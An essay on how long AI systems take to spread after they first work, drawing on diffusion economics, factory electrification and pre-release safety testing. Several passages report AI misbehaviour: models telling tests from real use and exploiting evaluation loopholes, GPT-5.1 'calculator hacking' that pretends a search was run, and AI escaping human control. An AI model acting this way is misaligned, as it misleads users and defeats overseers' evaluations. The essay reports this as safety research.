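# The lag between AI capability and deployment, and the time it leaves for safety work

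## What separates a working technology from a widely used one

A new technology usually comes into wide use years after it first works, and often decades after. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but American factories did not get most of their power from electricity until about 1920. Economists have studied such delays since the 1950s, partly to learn why some countries are so much richer than others and why productivity can stagnate during a technical revolution. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in these delays because they leave time for safety work. The deployment lag is the time between when an AI system can first do a task and when most hospitals, banks or ministries depend on it for that task. During the lag, researchers can test the system, its developer can release it in stages, and its users can learn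 to monitor it. How much anyone can count on that time depends on how long the lag lasts and how suddenly it ends.

### From invention to diffusion

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four processes that are often lumped together as "progress in AI" but happen at different speeds. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require new ways of organising firms as well as new norms and laws.

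Product development alone can take a long time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became very strong after only a few hours of play against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let the cars collect better data, which further improved the driving. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could widen each round of trials. Adoption adds another delay, even when the product is free. A company can release an AI tool worldwide in an afternoon, but people will still need time to adapt their routines to it and learn where it goes wrong.

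The usual picture of diffusion is an S-shaped curve. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, traces it to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 studied how hybrid corn seed spread among farmers in the American Midwest. At first only a few farmers plant the new seed, and its share of the acreage rises slowly. The rise speeds up until the share reaches half of its final level, then slows, and the share levels off as the last adopters switch. Economists fit such data with a logistic curve, which has three parameters: the final share, the speed of the climb, and the date of the halfway point.

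Economists have several explanations for the shape of the adoption curve, and they differ on whether adoption can come suddenly. In "epidemic" models, people adopt after learning from others who already have, so the pace depends on how many users there are to learn from. In "rank" models, possible users differ in size, skills and ownership, and each adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for it. An outside event that affects every firm, such as a jump in wages, would then make adoption worthwhile for many of them at once. Epidemic models give no particular reason to expect such a sudden rise. In other models, which stress rivalry, the benefit of adopting may shrink as competitors adopt, or early adopters may gain an advantage.

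Every logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so a steep stretch of the adoption curve is not by itself evidence of a rush. Diffusion speed, strictly defined, is the yearly change in the logarithm of the ratio of adopters to non-adopters. It stays constant along a logistic curve that ends with everyone adopting. An adoption burst is a period when this speed rises far above its usual level for the technology.

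The S-curve also describes only whether people use a technology, not how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes intensity of use, such as kilowatt-hours per person. This matters for AI because a firm with one chatbot subscription and a firm that has handed its claims department to AI agents both count as adopters, though a fault in the system would do far more damage at the second.

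### When a capability arrives

The start of the deployment lag is surprisingly hard to date. One example is the ability of an AI system to complete a programming task that takes a skilled person an hour. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a "time horizon". It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 32 to 106 minutes. METR had added that model to its list in April 2025, so if succeeding half the time is the standard, the capability arrived around the spring of 2025.

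Few employers would accept a system that fails half the time. METR's announcement for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in the online post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, put the model's time horizon at nearly five hours for 50 percent success but only 27 minutes for 80 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slightly longer 80 percent horizon of 32 minutes. At the end of 2025, then, models could complete one-hour tasks with 50 percent success but not yet with 80 percent. They probably reached one hour at 80 percent in the first half of 2026, since in May of that year METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

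Failures also cluster in particular tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A firm that could predict which tasks fall into each group could use the model profitably long before its average success rate looked good, but without that knowledge the firm would have to check all of the model's work.

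Passing a test is a lower bar than producing work that someone wants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which automated tests decide whether a fix works. The maintainers either accepted each change or requested revisions, giving as their main reason that it did not work, broke other code, or was of poor quality. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore reports the AI results as a share of that human baseline, so a model whose changes were approved 34 percent of the time would score 50. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* sums up the result in its title,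 but overstates it somewhat by saying that the maintainers would "never" merge that half. Maintainers who did not accept a change were requesting revisions, which programmers routinely make. Still, a benchmark score that counts those changes as solved makes usable work seem to arrive earlier than it does.

Cost can also delay deployment. Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026) note in *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, that automation can be technically feasible but unprofitable at current costs. METR's tasks also don't represent jobs, because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge could do in two hours, and an experienced employee would get more done in that time.

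Dating the arrival of a capability requires specifying the task, the success rate, who judges success, and the price. The choice of standard affects how reassuring a long lag looks. Measured from the first impressive benchmark score, the lag before wide use will be long, but for much of that time the system people eventually adopt may not yet exist, so nobody can test it.

### Electrification

The electrification of American factories is the standard historical example of a long lag. The economic historian Paul David made it famous around 1990 as a parallel to the computer, which at the time seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity figures. According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, and at the end of that decade electric motors supplied well under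 0.5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. He puts the electric share at roughly 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put it at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. On these figures, it took about 38 years from the first power station for electricity to supply half of factory power.

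The main reason for the delay was the factory itself. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a plant worked before electricity. One large steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room stopped until someone repaired it.

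Factory owners who bought electric motors at first replaced only their steam engines and kept the pulleys and shafts. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in its basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through pulleys and shafts. This saved some trouble with coal and water but didn't change the building or the flow of work. Engineers next gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft ("group drive"), and eventually gave each machine its own motor ("unit drive"). The large gains came only with unit drive. Without overhead shafting, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, its machines could stand in the order of the work, and one department could shut down for changes while the others ran.

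An owner had to build a new plant to get these gains, and the old one usually still worked. David and Wright argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because it did not pay to scrap serviceable factories designed for steam and water. They also point to electricity itself, which became much cheaper in real terms only after 1914–1917, when large regional utilities took over from small local plants.

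The length of the lag again depends on when we date the capability. The first factory motor probably ran in 1883, but direct-current motors before 1885 usually had less than one horsepower. In 1891, according to an engineer's lecture that Devine cites, small users of power could often save money with electricity, while large plants still did better with steam. A mill owner who kept a big steam engine that year was making a sensible choice. If we date the capability from the arrival of cheap, plentiful current rather than from Edison's first station, the lag is years instead of the usual four decades.

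Productivity surged when the lag ended. In American manufacturing, output per unit of capital and labour combined had grown by less than one percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than five percent a year, and David and Wright found the acceleration in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They attribute it to a combination of events. Business conditions favoured investment in new plants, and labour had become expensive. After war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years before.

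The electric share of factory power, however, did not surge. The ratio of electric to other power grew by about 19 percent a year between 1899 and 1904, and by about 15 percent a year both from 1904 to 1919 and in the 1920s. There are too few data points to rule out a short burst within any of these intervals, but taken as they stand, the figures fit an ordinary S-curve. The quick change seems to have been the rebuilding of factories to make full use of a technology that most of them already had. Electrification is thus good evidence for long lags, but weaker evidence for sudden adoption than its reputation suggests.

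### Lags across many technologies

One famous case could be an exception, so economists have tried to measure lags across many technologies at once. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier version with the same title (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years, so the average is a poor predictor of any single case. Differences between technologies accounted for about half of the variation, and differences between countries for less than a fifth. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, so the acceleration began long before digital technology.

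The 45 years run from a technology's invention to when a country first uses it, not to when half of the country's people or firms use it. Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these starting dates from a model instead of looking them up. In the model, a country gains a lot from the first versions of a technology it adopts and less from each later one, so the curve of its use over time bends, and the amount of bend indicates how long ago use began.

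Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise for 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Their estimates range from 117 years for eighteenth-century spinning machinery, through 49 for electricity and 14 for personal computers, to 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. The trend towards shorter lags is clear, but the comparison makes recent lags look shorter than they were. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, after product development was over, and measure its spread by the number of people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. For solar power, they start from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954 and find a lag of 56 years.

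AI may well continue the trend toward shorter lags. Brault and colleagues write that electricity took roughly 40 years to show up in American manufacturing productivity, while information technology took about a decade. They note that AI could have its effects sooner, because it is mainly software that companies can distribute over the internet at almost no cost. But Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI's effects to take decades.

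### The argument in five premises

An argument about the safety window starts from this history. The safety window is the time available to evaluate a system and put safeguards in place before its use passes a level at which failures would do serious harm. If societies take decades to absorb a new technology, they would seem to have decades to make it safe, but this argument, which has five premises, is less reassuring.

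1. Adoption trails capability. This would be false for AI if most possible users took up a system for a task within weeks or months of its first doing that task reliably and affordably.

2. Adoption comes in bursts, and shocks such as recessions, rivals' moves or rising labour costs set them off, not technical readiness. This would be false if diffusion speed stayed much the same through such shocks, or rose only when the technology itself became better or cheaper.

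3. AI will follow this pattern. This would be false if AI spread at a steady rate through recessions and competitive scares, whatever earlier technologies did.

4. A burst leaves less time for evaluation, for staged rollout (release to successively larger groups, with a check before each step) and for oversight. This would be false if developers, users and regulators carried out the same checks in a burst as in calmer times, and held back wider use until they had finished.

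5. The missing work cannot all be done in advance, during the lag. This would be false if tests on a system in limited use could reveal every serious failure that appears when millions of people depend on it, and if the tested system were the one that people later adopted.

From these it follows that a long lag is not a dependable safety margin.

The first premise, that adoption trails capability, makes it plausible that the lag leaves time for safety work. If it were false, there would be no lag to rely on, and the conclusion would still hold. The conclusion depends more on the second and third premises, because without bursts of adoption, growing use would itself give warning, and people could add safeguards as they went. These two premises need not always hold; a substantial chance of a burst is enough, since a margin that fails in one recession out of three is not dependable. AI also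 lacks one of the constraints that slowed electrification. A factory owner in 1900 had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors. An office that already runs on networked computers still has to reorganise its work around AI, but it can start using AI first, in a hurry if need be, and reorganise afterwards.

The fifth premise is the most open to a practical reply, which is that people could use the lag better. Regulators can write standards, developers can build monitoring tools and hospitals can train staff before a rush begins, without knowing when it will come. But some of the evidence is hard to get early. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisers were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder because models more often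 distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It also describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. AI models also change much faster than electric motors did. On METR's revised figures, the longest task that a leading model could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about one hour to more than five between April and December 2025. If a burst of adoption came after a lag of several years, most firms would be taking up systems that nobody could have tested when the lag began.

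## How much time a given pattern of adoption leaves

Two technologies can take equally long to reach half of their possible users and still leave very different amounts of time for safety work. Some of that work needs only the system and a laboratory, but the rest cannot start until people use the system for real tasks.

The safety window runs from a capability's arrival to the point where it is used widely enough for failures to do serious harm. That point depends on the task. Every office in a country could use a faulty tool for drafting invitations without much danger, but a faulty system for setting drug doses would do serious harm even if only a few percent of hospitals used it. In the examples below, the window ends when half of possible users have adopted, so its length equals the deployment lag to that level. The start of rollout, taken here as the date when 5 percent of possible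 users have adopted, divides the window into two parts. The length of the first part depends on how long people wait before they begin to adopt, and the length of the second depends on diffusion speed.

### What tests can find before rollout

Before rollout, a developer can measure a system's capabilities, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and fix any faults found. If an earlier version already has users, the developer can also simulate ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of doing this at OpenAI. The researchers took real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the newer model write the next reply. Automated graders counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use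 of tools. The researchers compared these rates with those the same graders found in real traffic after release.

When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's standard test of difficult prompts. The simulation also gave the models fewer clues that they were being tested than standard evaluations did. A detector classified at least 98.9 percent of runs in standard evaluations as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

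Simulations can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of containing even one case, but a service that handles ten million a day will produce one a day on average.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a partial solution to this problem. A prompt that draws a harmless answer once may draw a harmful one on the hundredth try, so they estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, and they extrapolated the trend to much larger numbers of prompts. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 came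 within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. But the method assumes that later prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt to what they see. In practice, attackers do adapt, and ordinary users find uses for a system that the developer never thought of.

Effects on institutions take longer to show. A hospital can't tell whether its doctors have stopped checking a system's advice until they have worked with it for some time. Laboratory tests can't shorten that time much, because the hospital itself has to be tested.

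### Diffusion speed and the time it allows

To turn a pattern of adoption into years, let *m* be the share of possible users who have adopted. In the notation of Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, diffusion speed is then the yearly change in ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)). At 5 percent adoption the ratio inside the logarithm is 5 to 95, or 1/19. At 50 percent it is 1. The logarithm therefore has to rise by ln(19), which is about 2.94, and the rollout from 5 to 50 percent takes

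ln(19) / speed ≈ 2.94 / speed years.

At a speed of 0.5, the rollout takes 5.9 years. That speed is realistic for AI so far. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites survey results in which the share of US employees using AI at work rose from 20 to 40 percent in two years, a speed of about 0.5. At a speed of 2, which would be a burst by that standard, the rollout takes 1.5 years.

Suppose two technologies each reach half of their possible users 6.9 years after the capability arrives. One starts early and spreads slowly, while the other starts late and spreads fast. Suppose also that field evaluation and repair take two years and can begin at 5 percent adoption. Times in the table are in years since the capability arrived.

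| | Early and slow | Late and fast |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion speed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Adoption reaches 5 percent | year 1.0 | year 5.4 |
| Adoption reaches 50 percent | year 6.9 | year 6.9 |
| Evaluation and repair finish | year 3.0 | year 7.4 |
| Adoption at that point | 13 percent | 74 percent |
| Time to spare | 3.9 years | half a year short |

By the time the repairs are ready, about one possible user in eight depends on the slow technology, compared with three in four for the fast one. The two are therefore not equally safe, even though their deployment lags are the same.

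The result depends heavily on both assumptions. Two years of work fit into the rollout only if the speed stays below about 1.5. If the work took six months, it would fit at any speed up to 5.9, and for the late technology it would finish with nearly a year to spare. If serious harm began at 20 percent adoption instead of 50, the rollout would leave only 1.56/speed years, and two years of work would fit only at speeds below 0.8.

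On a logistic curve, a faster rollout leaves less chance to discover a system's faults before adoption reaches 50 percent, even though more people use the system sooner. Total use between 5 and 50 percent adoption is 0.64/speed years per possible user. With a million possible users, that makes about 1.3 million user-years at a speed of 0.5 and 0.3 million at a speed of 2. A failure that occurs on average once in a million user-years therefore has a 72 percent chance of appearing in that period at the slower speed and a 27 percent chance at the faster one.

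Real rollouts are less regular than this. Anzoategui and colleagues note that diffusion tends to be faster early on. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) notes that the steepness of a fitted logistic curve gives only an average speed, and measures the stretches from 0 to 10, 10 to 30 and 30 to 50 percent separately. A rollout that starts fast and then slows spends less time at low levels of adoption, where a mistake hurts the fewest people, than its average speed implies.

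### When repairs have to queue

The table gives both technologies the same two years for evaluation and repair, but fast adoption could slow that work. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a similar problem for workers who lose their jobs to automation and need retraining. Both of its scenarios end with the same amount of automation, but adoption goes from 10 to 90 percent in 14.6 years in the slow one and 4.4 years in the fast one (diffusion speeds of about 0.3 and 1.0). The retraining system's yearly capacity equals the peak inflow of the slow scenario. In the fast scenario the peak inflow is more than three times as high, so a queue forms, workers wait longer, and more of them give up. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent in the slow scenario, a figure Levy Yeyati matched to data, to 26 percent in the fast one.

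Some safety work has the same structure. An auditor or a trainer can serve only so many banks or hospitals at a time, so each new adopter lengthens the wait for the others and has little reason to take that into account. In Levy Yeyati's model, one more displaced worker at the peak costs the other people in the system the equivalent of 1.3 years of average earnings. Faults in the AI model itself are different, because the developer can correct the model once for everybody. A rush should therefore mainly slow the work that each adopter needs separately, such as setting up monitoring and teaching staff when to overrule the system.

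Slow adoption helps only if there is already reasonable capacity to respond. In Levy Yeyati's model, when retraining places are very scarce, many workers give up even in the slow scenario, and the additional harm from faster adoption starts to shrink. A regulator with hardly any inspectors would likewise gain little from a slow rollout.

### The version people tested and the version they adopt

The late technology in the table leaves 5.4 years for laboratory work before its rollout, but how much of that work still applies by then depends on how often the developer replaces the system. Williams and colleagues analysed conversations from four models of the GPT-5 series, which OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026, or one every two to three months. At that pace a developer would release more than 20 versions in 5.4 years, and most organisations that joined a late rush would be using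 one of the last.

New versions can bring new faults. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Tests of the previous model could not have measured this, but Williams and colleagues concluded afterwards that a simulation with GPT-5.1 itself would have exposed it before release. Even a known fault's frequency can be hard to predict. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the graders found 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, which better engineering might remove.

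An optimist could reply that evaluation during the lag takes few resources and that much of it carries over to later versions. The same experiments partly support this. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 misbehaviour rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but 9 did not. Assuming that every rate would stay the same was a strong forecast, and the simulation was no better on average. Old test material also kept much of its value. Replacing recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, increased the typical error for the GPT-5 models only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Developers can also rerun the graders they have built on each new version.

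So the reply holds when the next version does similar work for similar people, with similar access to tools, and when its failures are common enough to show up in a test. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not cover sudden changes in what a model is able or allowed to do. Testing a system that summarises invoices gives little evidence about how a later version that pays them will behave. A burst of adoption would make these conditions harder to meet, because it brings in users whose tasks are missing from the old conversations. A technology whose adoption starts late also has few such conversations. OpenAI could simulate the use of its new models because people were already using the old ones on a very large scale.

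Work that does not depend on the details of a model probably carries over most reliably, though it does not replace the field evaluation. Examples include a procedure for reporting incidents and a contract that lets a hospital switch a system off.

### The build-up of unused capability

Developers keep improving their systems while potential users wait to adopt them, so the gap between what the systems can do and what people do with them may widen. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) calls this gap a capability overhang and tries to measure it by the amount of reasoning ChatGPT performs for each user. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much reasoning as the median user. Among active users at paying business customers, 19 percent had never used data analysis, one of the more advanced functions.

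An overhang can make a later rush more dangerous than the adoption curve suggests. A firm that adopts early starts with a weak system, sees how it fails, and hands over more work as the system improves. A firm that waits five years and then adopts under pressure may give a whole department's work to a system that nobody there has supervised. OpenAI puts the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can perform at about seven months. If that rate continued, the length would double about nine times during the 5.4 years before the late technology's rollout. More capable systems may also do serious harm at a lower level of use, in which case the time for safety work runs out well before adoption reaches half.

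In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, worsens catastrophic risks because the shocks are much more sudden when they come.

However, there may be less unused capability than OpenAI's figures suggest. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that the product does not clearly meet a demand. OpenAI sells the product, so it has an interest in describing light use as untapped potential. Heavy users of most software do far more with it than typical users. METR's code reviews also show that work can pass a test without being acceptable.

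If people do not use a function because it is not useful to them, a recession will not make them start. The relevant overhang consists of uses that would already be profitable, or would become so after a moderate change in wages or prices. OpenAI's measure does not separate these from other uses, so the sevenfold gap is not an estimate of how much additional use a shock could cause.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

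The safety window concerns harm that grows with the number of ordinary users. That number matters much less for deliberate attacks, since a terrorist group needs only one copy of a capable model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a different measure for such cases, the "adaptation buffer", which is the time between learning that bad actors will soon be able to use AI for some harmful purpose and that capability becoming widely available.

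The buffer closes because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. According to Toner, a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She concludes that governments can hope to control access to the most advanced systems at any given time, but not to keep a particular dangerous capability out of circulation indefinitely.

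Toner would use the buffer to prepare defences, for example by helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security or by stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues call such work adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. To protect itself against AI-written phishing emails, a company could make its employees' addresses harder to collect, train employees to recognise the emails, and plan for the case in which someone is fooled.

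A long deployment lag does not extend this buffer. Hospitals might take ten years to adopt AI while criminals become able to attack them with it in two, and hospitals that adopt AI slowly may also be slow to adopt AI-based defences. The safety window opens when a system can first do a task, but the buffer can open earlier if someone forecasts the capability. Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer, which are to improve forecasting and to delay wide availability for a limited time. Developers already create such a delay when they keep their best models private and comparable open models follow months or years later.

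That delay may have a downside if Narayanan is right that restricting access makes the eventual shock more sudden. This objection applies less to Toner's proposal than to indefinite nonproliferation, because she wants defenders to use the delay to prepare for the release. She does not claim that the buffer will always be long enough. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption, she would not be optimistic, and she does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

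### Change that outpaces response

Control does not necessarily fall further behind with each release, even though new versions of GPT-5 came every two to three months and field evaluation and repair in the worked example take two years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability–control gap" as the consequential capabilities of AI systems minus the capacity of people and institutions to evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. The paper acknowledges that the two have no common scale, so the subtraction is only a way of organising the question, but it separates the timing of changes from their size. The gap widens if capabilities grow by more than control does, and this can be false even when changes arrive faster than responses. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, or the developer may postpone deployment until a response is ready.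 However, a gap that stays the same may have been too wide from the start.

The same reading applies to the late technology's missing half-year. It is dangerous only for failures that no existing restriction covers, and only if users go ahead without waiting for the repairs. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system read patient records but not change them. The developer can replace the model every ten weeks, and as long as the restriction works, no new version can corrupt a record. If the hospital then runs short of staff and lets the system enter prescriptions, it removes that protection in an afternoon, without any change to the model.

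## Whether firms adopt technology faster in downturns

In a recession, a firm loses less by stopping work to install a new technology, but it may also expect to gain less from the technology and lack the cash to pay for it. Economists disagree about which effect is larger. Their disagreement matters for the second premise of the safety window argument, which lists recessions among the shocks that set off bursts of adoption. Most of the evidence comes from industrial machinery, computers and software before 2018, and much of it measures employment rather than adoption itself.

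### Why a slump could speed adoption

Installing a new technology often interrupts work. A factory has to stop a production line to rebuild it, and an insurer that redesigns its claims process has to take experienced clerks off claims. Firms lose the least business to these interruptions when demand is low. Some economists therefore compare a recession to a pit stop, in which a firm makes changes that would be too disruptive when it is busy.

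Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2018), in *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?*, built this idea into a model of the US economy. Every firm starts with an old technology. Each year it either keeps producing or tries to switch to a new technology, which needs more skilled workers and improves over time. A firm that tries to switch produces nothing that year. It also has to pay for the skilled staff and equipment that carry out the change, and its chance of success is only about one in three, though it can try again if it fails. Trying pays when

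chance of success × extra value of the new technology > profit given up + cost of the change.

A recession reduces the profit given up but has much less effect on the left-hand side, because the firm expects to use the new technology long after the recession ends. The invented figures below show how this can change the firm's decision.

| | Ordinary year | Slump | Slump with lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|
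| Profit given up | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Staff and equipment for the change | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total cost | 130 | 90 | 90 |
| Extra value of the new technology | 360 | 360 | 240 |
| Expected gain, at one chance in three | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| Does trying pay? | No | Yes | No |

The technology is the same in the first two columns. If many firms are close to the point where trying it is worthwhile, a slump can push them all past that point in the same year, without any technical advance. In the third column, the firm expects poor sales for years to come, so the slump no longer makes trying the technology more worthwhile.

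Workers face a similar choice. When wages are low or jobs are scarce, they lose less by going back to school, and US college enrolment rose markedly around the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. In Kopytov and colleagues' model, firms' adoption of technology and workers' schooling reinforce each other, because the new technology needs the skills that people acquire during the slump.

Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, review several other reasons to expect faster change in a recession, mostly to do with layoffs. Dismissed workers have few other offers, which makes it a good time for employers to reorganise. People also find layoffs fairer when an outside shock forces them on the employer. Managers who fear that the firm will close turn their attention from growth to efficiency. The least productive firms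 fail, and their workers and customers move to firms with newer methods. Unlike the pit-stop argument, these reasons don't require a firm to adopt anything new, because it can cut staff and rearrange the remaining work around software it bought years ago.

### Why a slump could slow adoption

The opposing view is that downturns slow adoption, partly because demand is weak. New technology usually arrives in new equipment, and a firm with idle machines has little reason to buy more. Credit is a second obstacle. The firm in the table has to find 30 for staff and equipment in a year when it earns nothing, and in a financial crisis its bank may refuse to lend even if the change would be profitable. Rabensteiner and Guschanski cite research on the Great Depression in which lost access to finance largely explains why patenting fell so much, and for so long, in the worst-affected parts of the United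 States. They also cite a study of British firms after 2008 that found weak demand and uncertainty to be the main obstacles to investment.

Uncertainty can delay adoption even when a firm has the money and the average prospects are good. Suppose an AI system costs 100, which the firm cannot recover, and will bring in either 170 or 50 with equal probability. On average it brings in 110, so the firm gains 10 by deploying it now. If the firm can wait until it knows which case it is in, it will deploy only in the good one and gain 70 half of the time, or 35 on average. Had the two outcomes been 120 and 100, waiting would have gained only 10, the same as deploying at once. The average is 110 in both examples, but the wider spread makes waiting more valuable. (The examples leave out interest and the income lost during the wait.)

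*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applied this reasoning, which economists call real-options theory, to companies considering AI. In Tewari's model, a company has three choices. It can deploy now, which earns income immediately but captures only part of any later improvement in AI, because the company has built its processes around current models. It can wait to see how much AI improves before deciding. Or it can run a pilot, which costs little and earns no income, but builds skills that make a later deployment more profitable. Greater uncertainty about future AI doesn't change the value of deploying now, but it raises the value of waiting and of the pilot, because the company can still decline to deploy if things turn out badly.

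The uncertainty in Tewari's model is about technology, whereas a recession mainly creates uncertainty about sales. But sales multiply the payoff just as better AI does, so uncertainty about them should also favour waiting, provided it is resolved before the company has to decide.

Weak current sales also discourage companies from deploying. In one of Tewari's examples, where the system costs 2, deploying is worth 0.358, a pilot 0.117 and waiting 0.014. The first period's income contributes 0.8 to the value of deploying. If a slump cut that income by a third and changed nothing else, deploying would be worth only about 0.09, and the company would do better to run a pilot. Tewari, who works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. The model also assumes that the company can pay for whatever it chooses, so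 it leaves out the credit problem.

A slump encourages adoption in the model of Kopytov and colleagues and discourages it in Tewari's because the models differ in one assumption. Kopytov and colleagues assume that a firm stops production while it adopts a technology and so gives up current income, whereas Tewari assumes that deployment produces income from the start. Each assumption fits some uses of AI. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot loses hardly any working time, so a slump gives it little additional reason to do so. An insurer that rebuilds its claims department around AI agents has to disrupt that department's work, and it may well lose the least income by doing this in a quiet year.

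### Routine jobs in American recessions

The best-known evidence for bursts concerns jobs. Jaimovich and Siu (2012), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, studied routine occupations in the United States, such as bank teller, secretary and machine operator, which consist mostly of tasks that follow set procedures. They used monthly survey data, which a later revision extends to the end of 2017. The share of the population employed in these occupations was roughly stable until the late 1980s, then fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017.

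Routine employment fell mainly around recessions and was mostly flat between them. Jaimovich and Siu looked at the period around each recession, from six months before the economy's peak to six months after its low point. They found that 88 percent of the decline took place in these three periods, which cover just under 6 of the 28 years. Routine employment fell by 6.2 percent in the two years around the low point of the 2001 recession, and by 11.3 percent in the two years around the 2009 low point.

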